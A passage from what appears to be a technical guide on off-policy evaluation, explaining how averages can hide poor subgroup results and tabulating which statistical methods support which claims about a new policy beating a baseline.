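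An average can also hide poor results for one group. Suppose the new policy succeeds on 84% of standard parts but only 24% of odd-shaped ones, which are a tenth of all parts. Its J is 0.78, so it beats an old controller that succeeds on 70% of each type, yet it is far worse for odd-shaped parts. When the groups consist of patients, the hospital should set a baseline for each group and divide δ among the bounds.

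### Which method supports which claim

The table assumes that the deployment environment matches the one that produced the data. "Short" means that the effective sample size is still large enough for the decision, which depends on both the number of steps and how similar the policies are.

| Action probabilities | Horizon | Trials of the new policy | Method | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
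| Not needed | Any | Enough for the planned test | Supervised runs with an exact bound | The policy beats the baseline, with error probability at most δ |
| Not needed | Any | A few dozen | Simulator or learned model corrected by real trials | The same claim with an exact interval, or an approximate one with a normal interval |
| Known | Short | None | Importance sampling with truncation, betting or Gaffke's method | The policy beats the baseline, with error probability at most δ |
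| Known | Long | None | Doubly robust estimates or state-based weights, compared with fitted Q-evaluation | The policy probably beats the baseline if the state and model assumptions hold, so a pilot is justified |
| Unknown | Short | None | Estimated probabilities or doubly robust estimates, with tests for hidden factors | The policy probably beats the baseline if the records contain every important factor |
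| Unknown | Long | None | Fitted Q-evaluation or a learned model, compared across several versions | The policy is worth studying further, but the evidence does not justify deployment |
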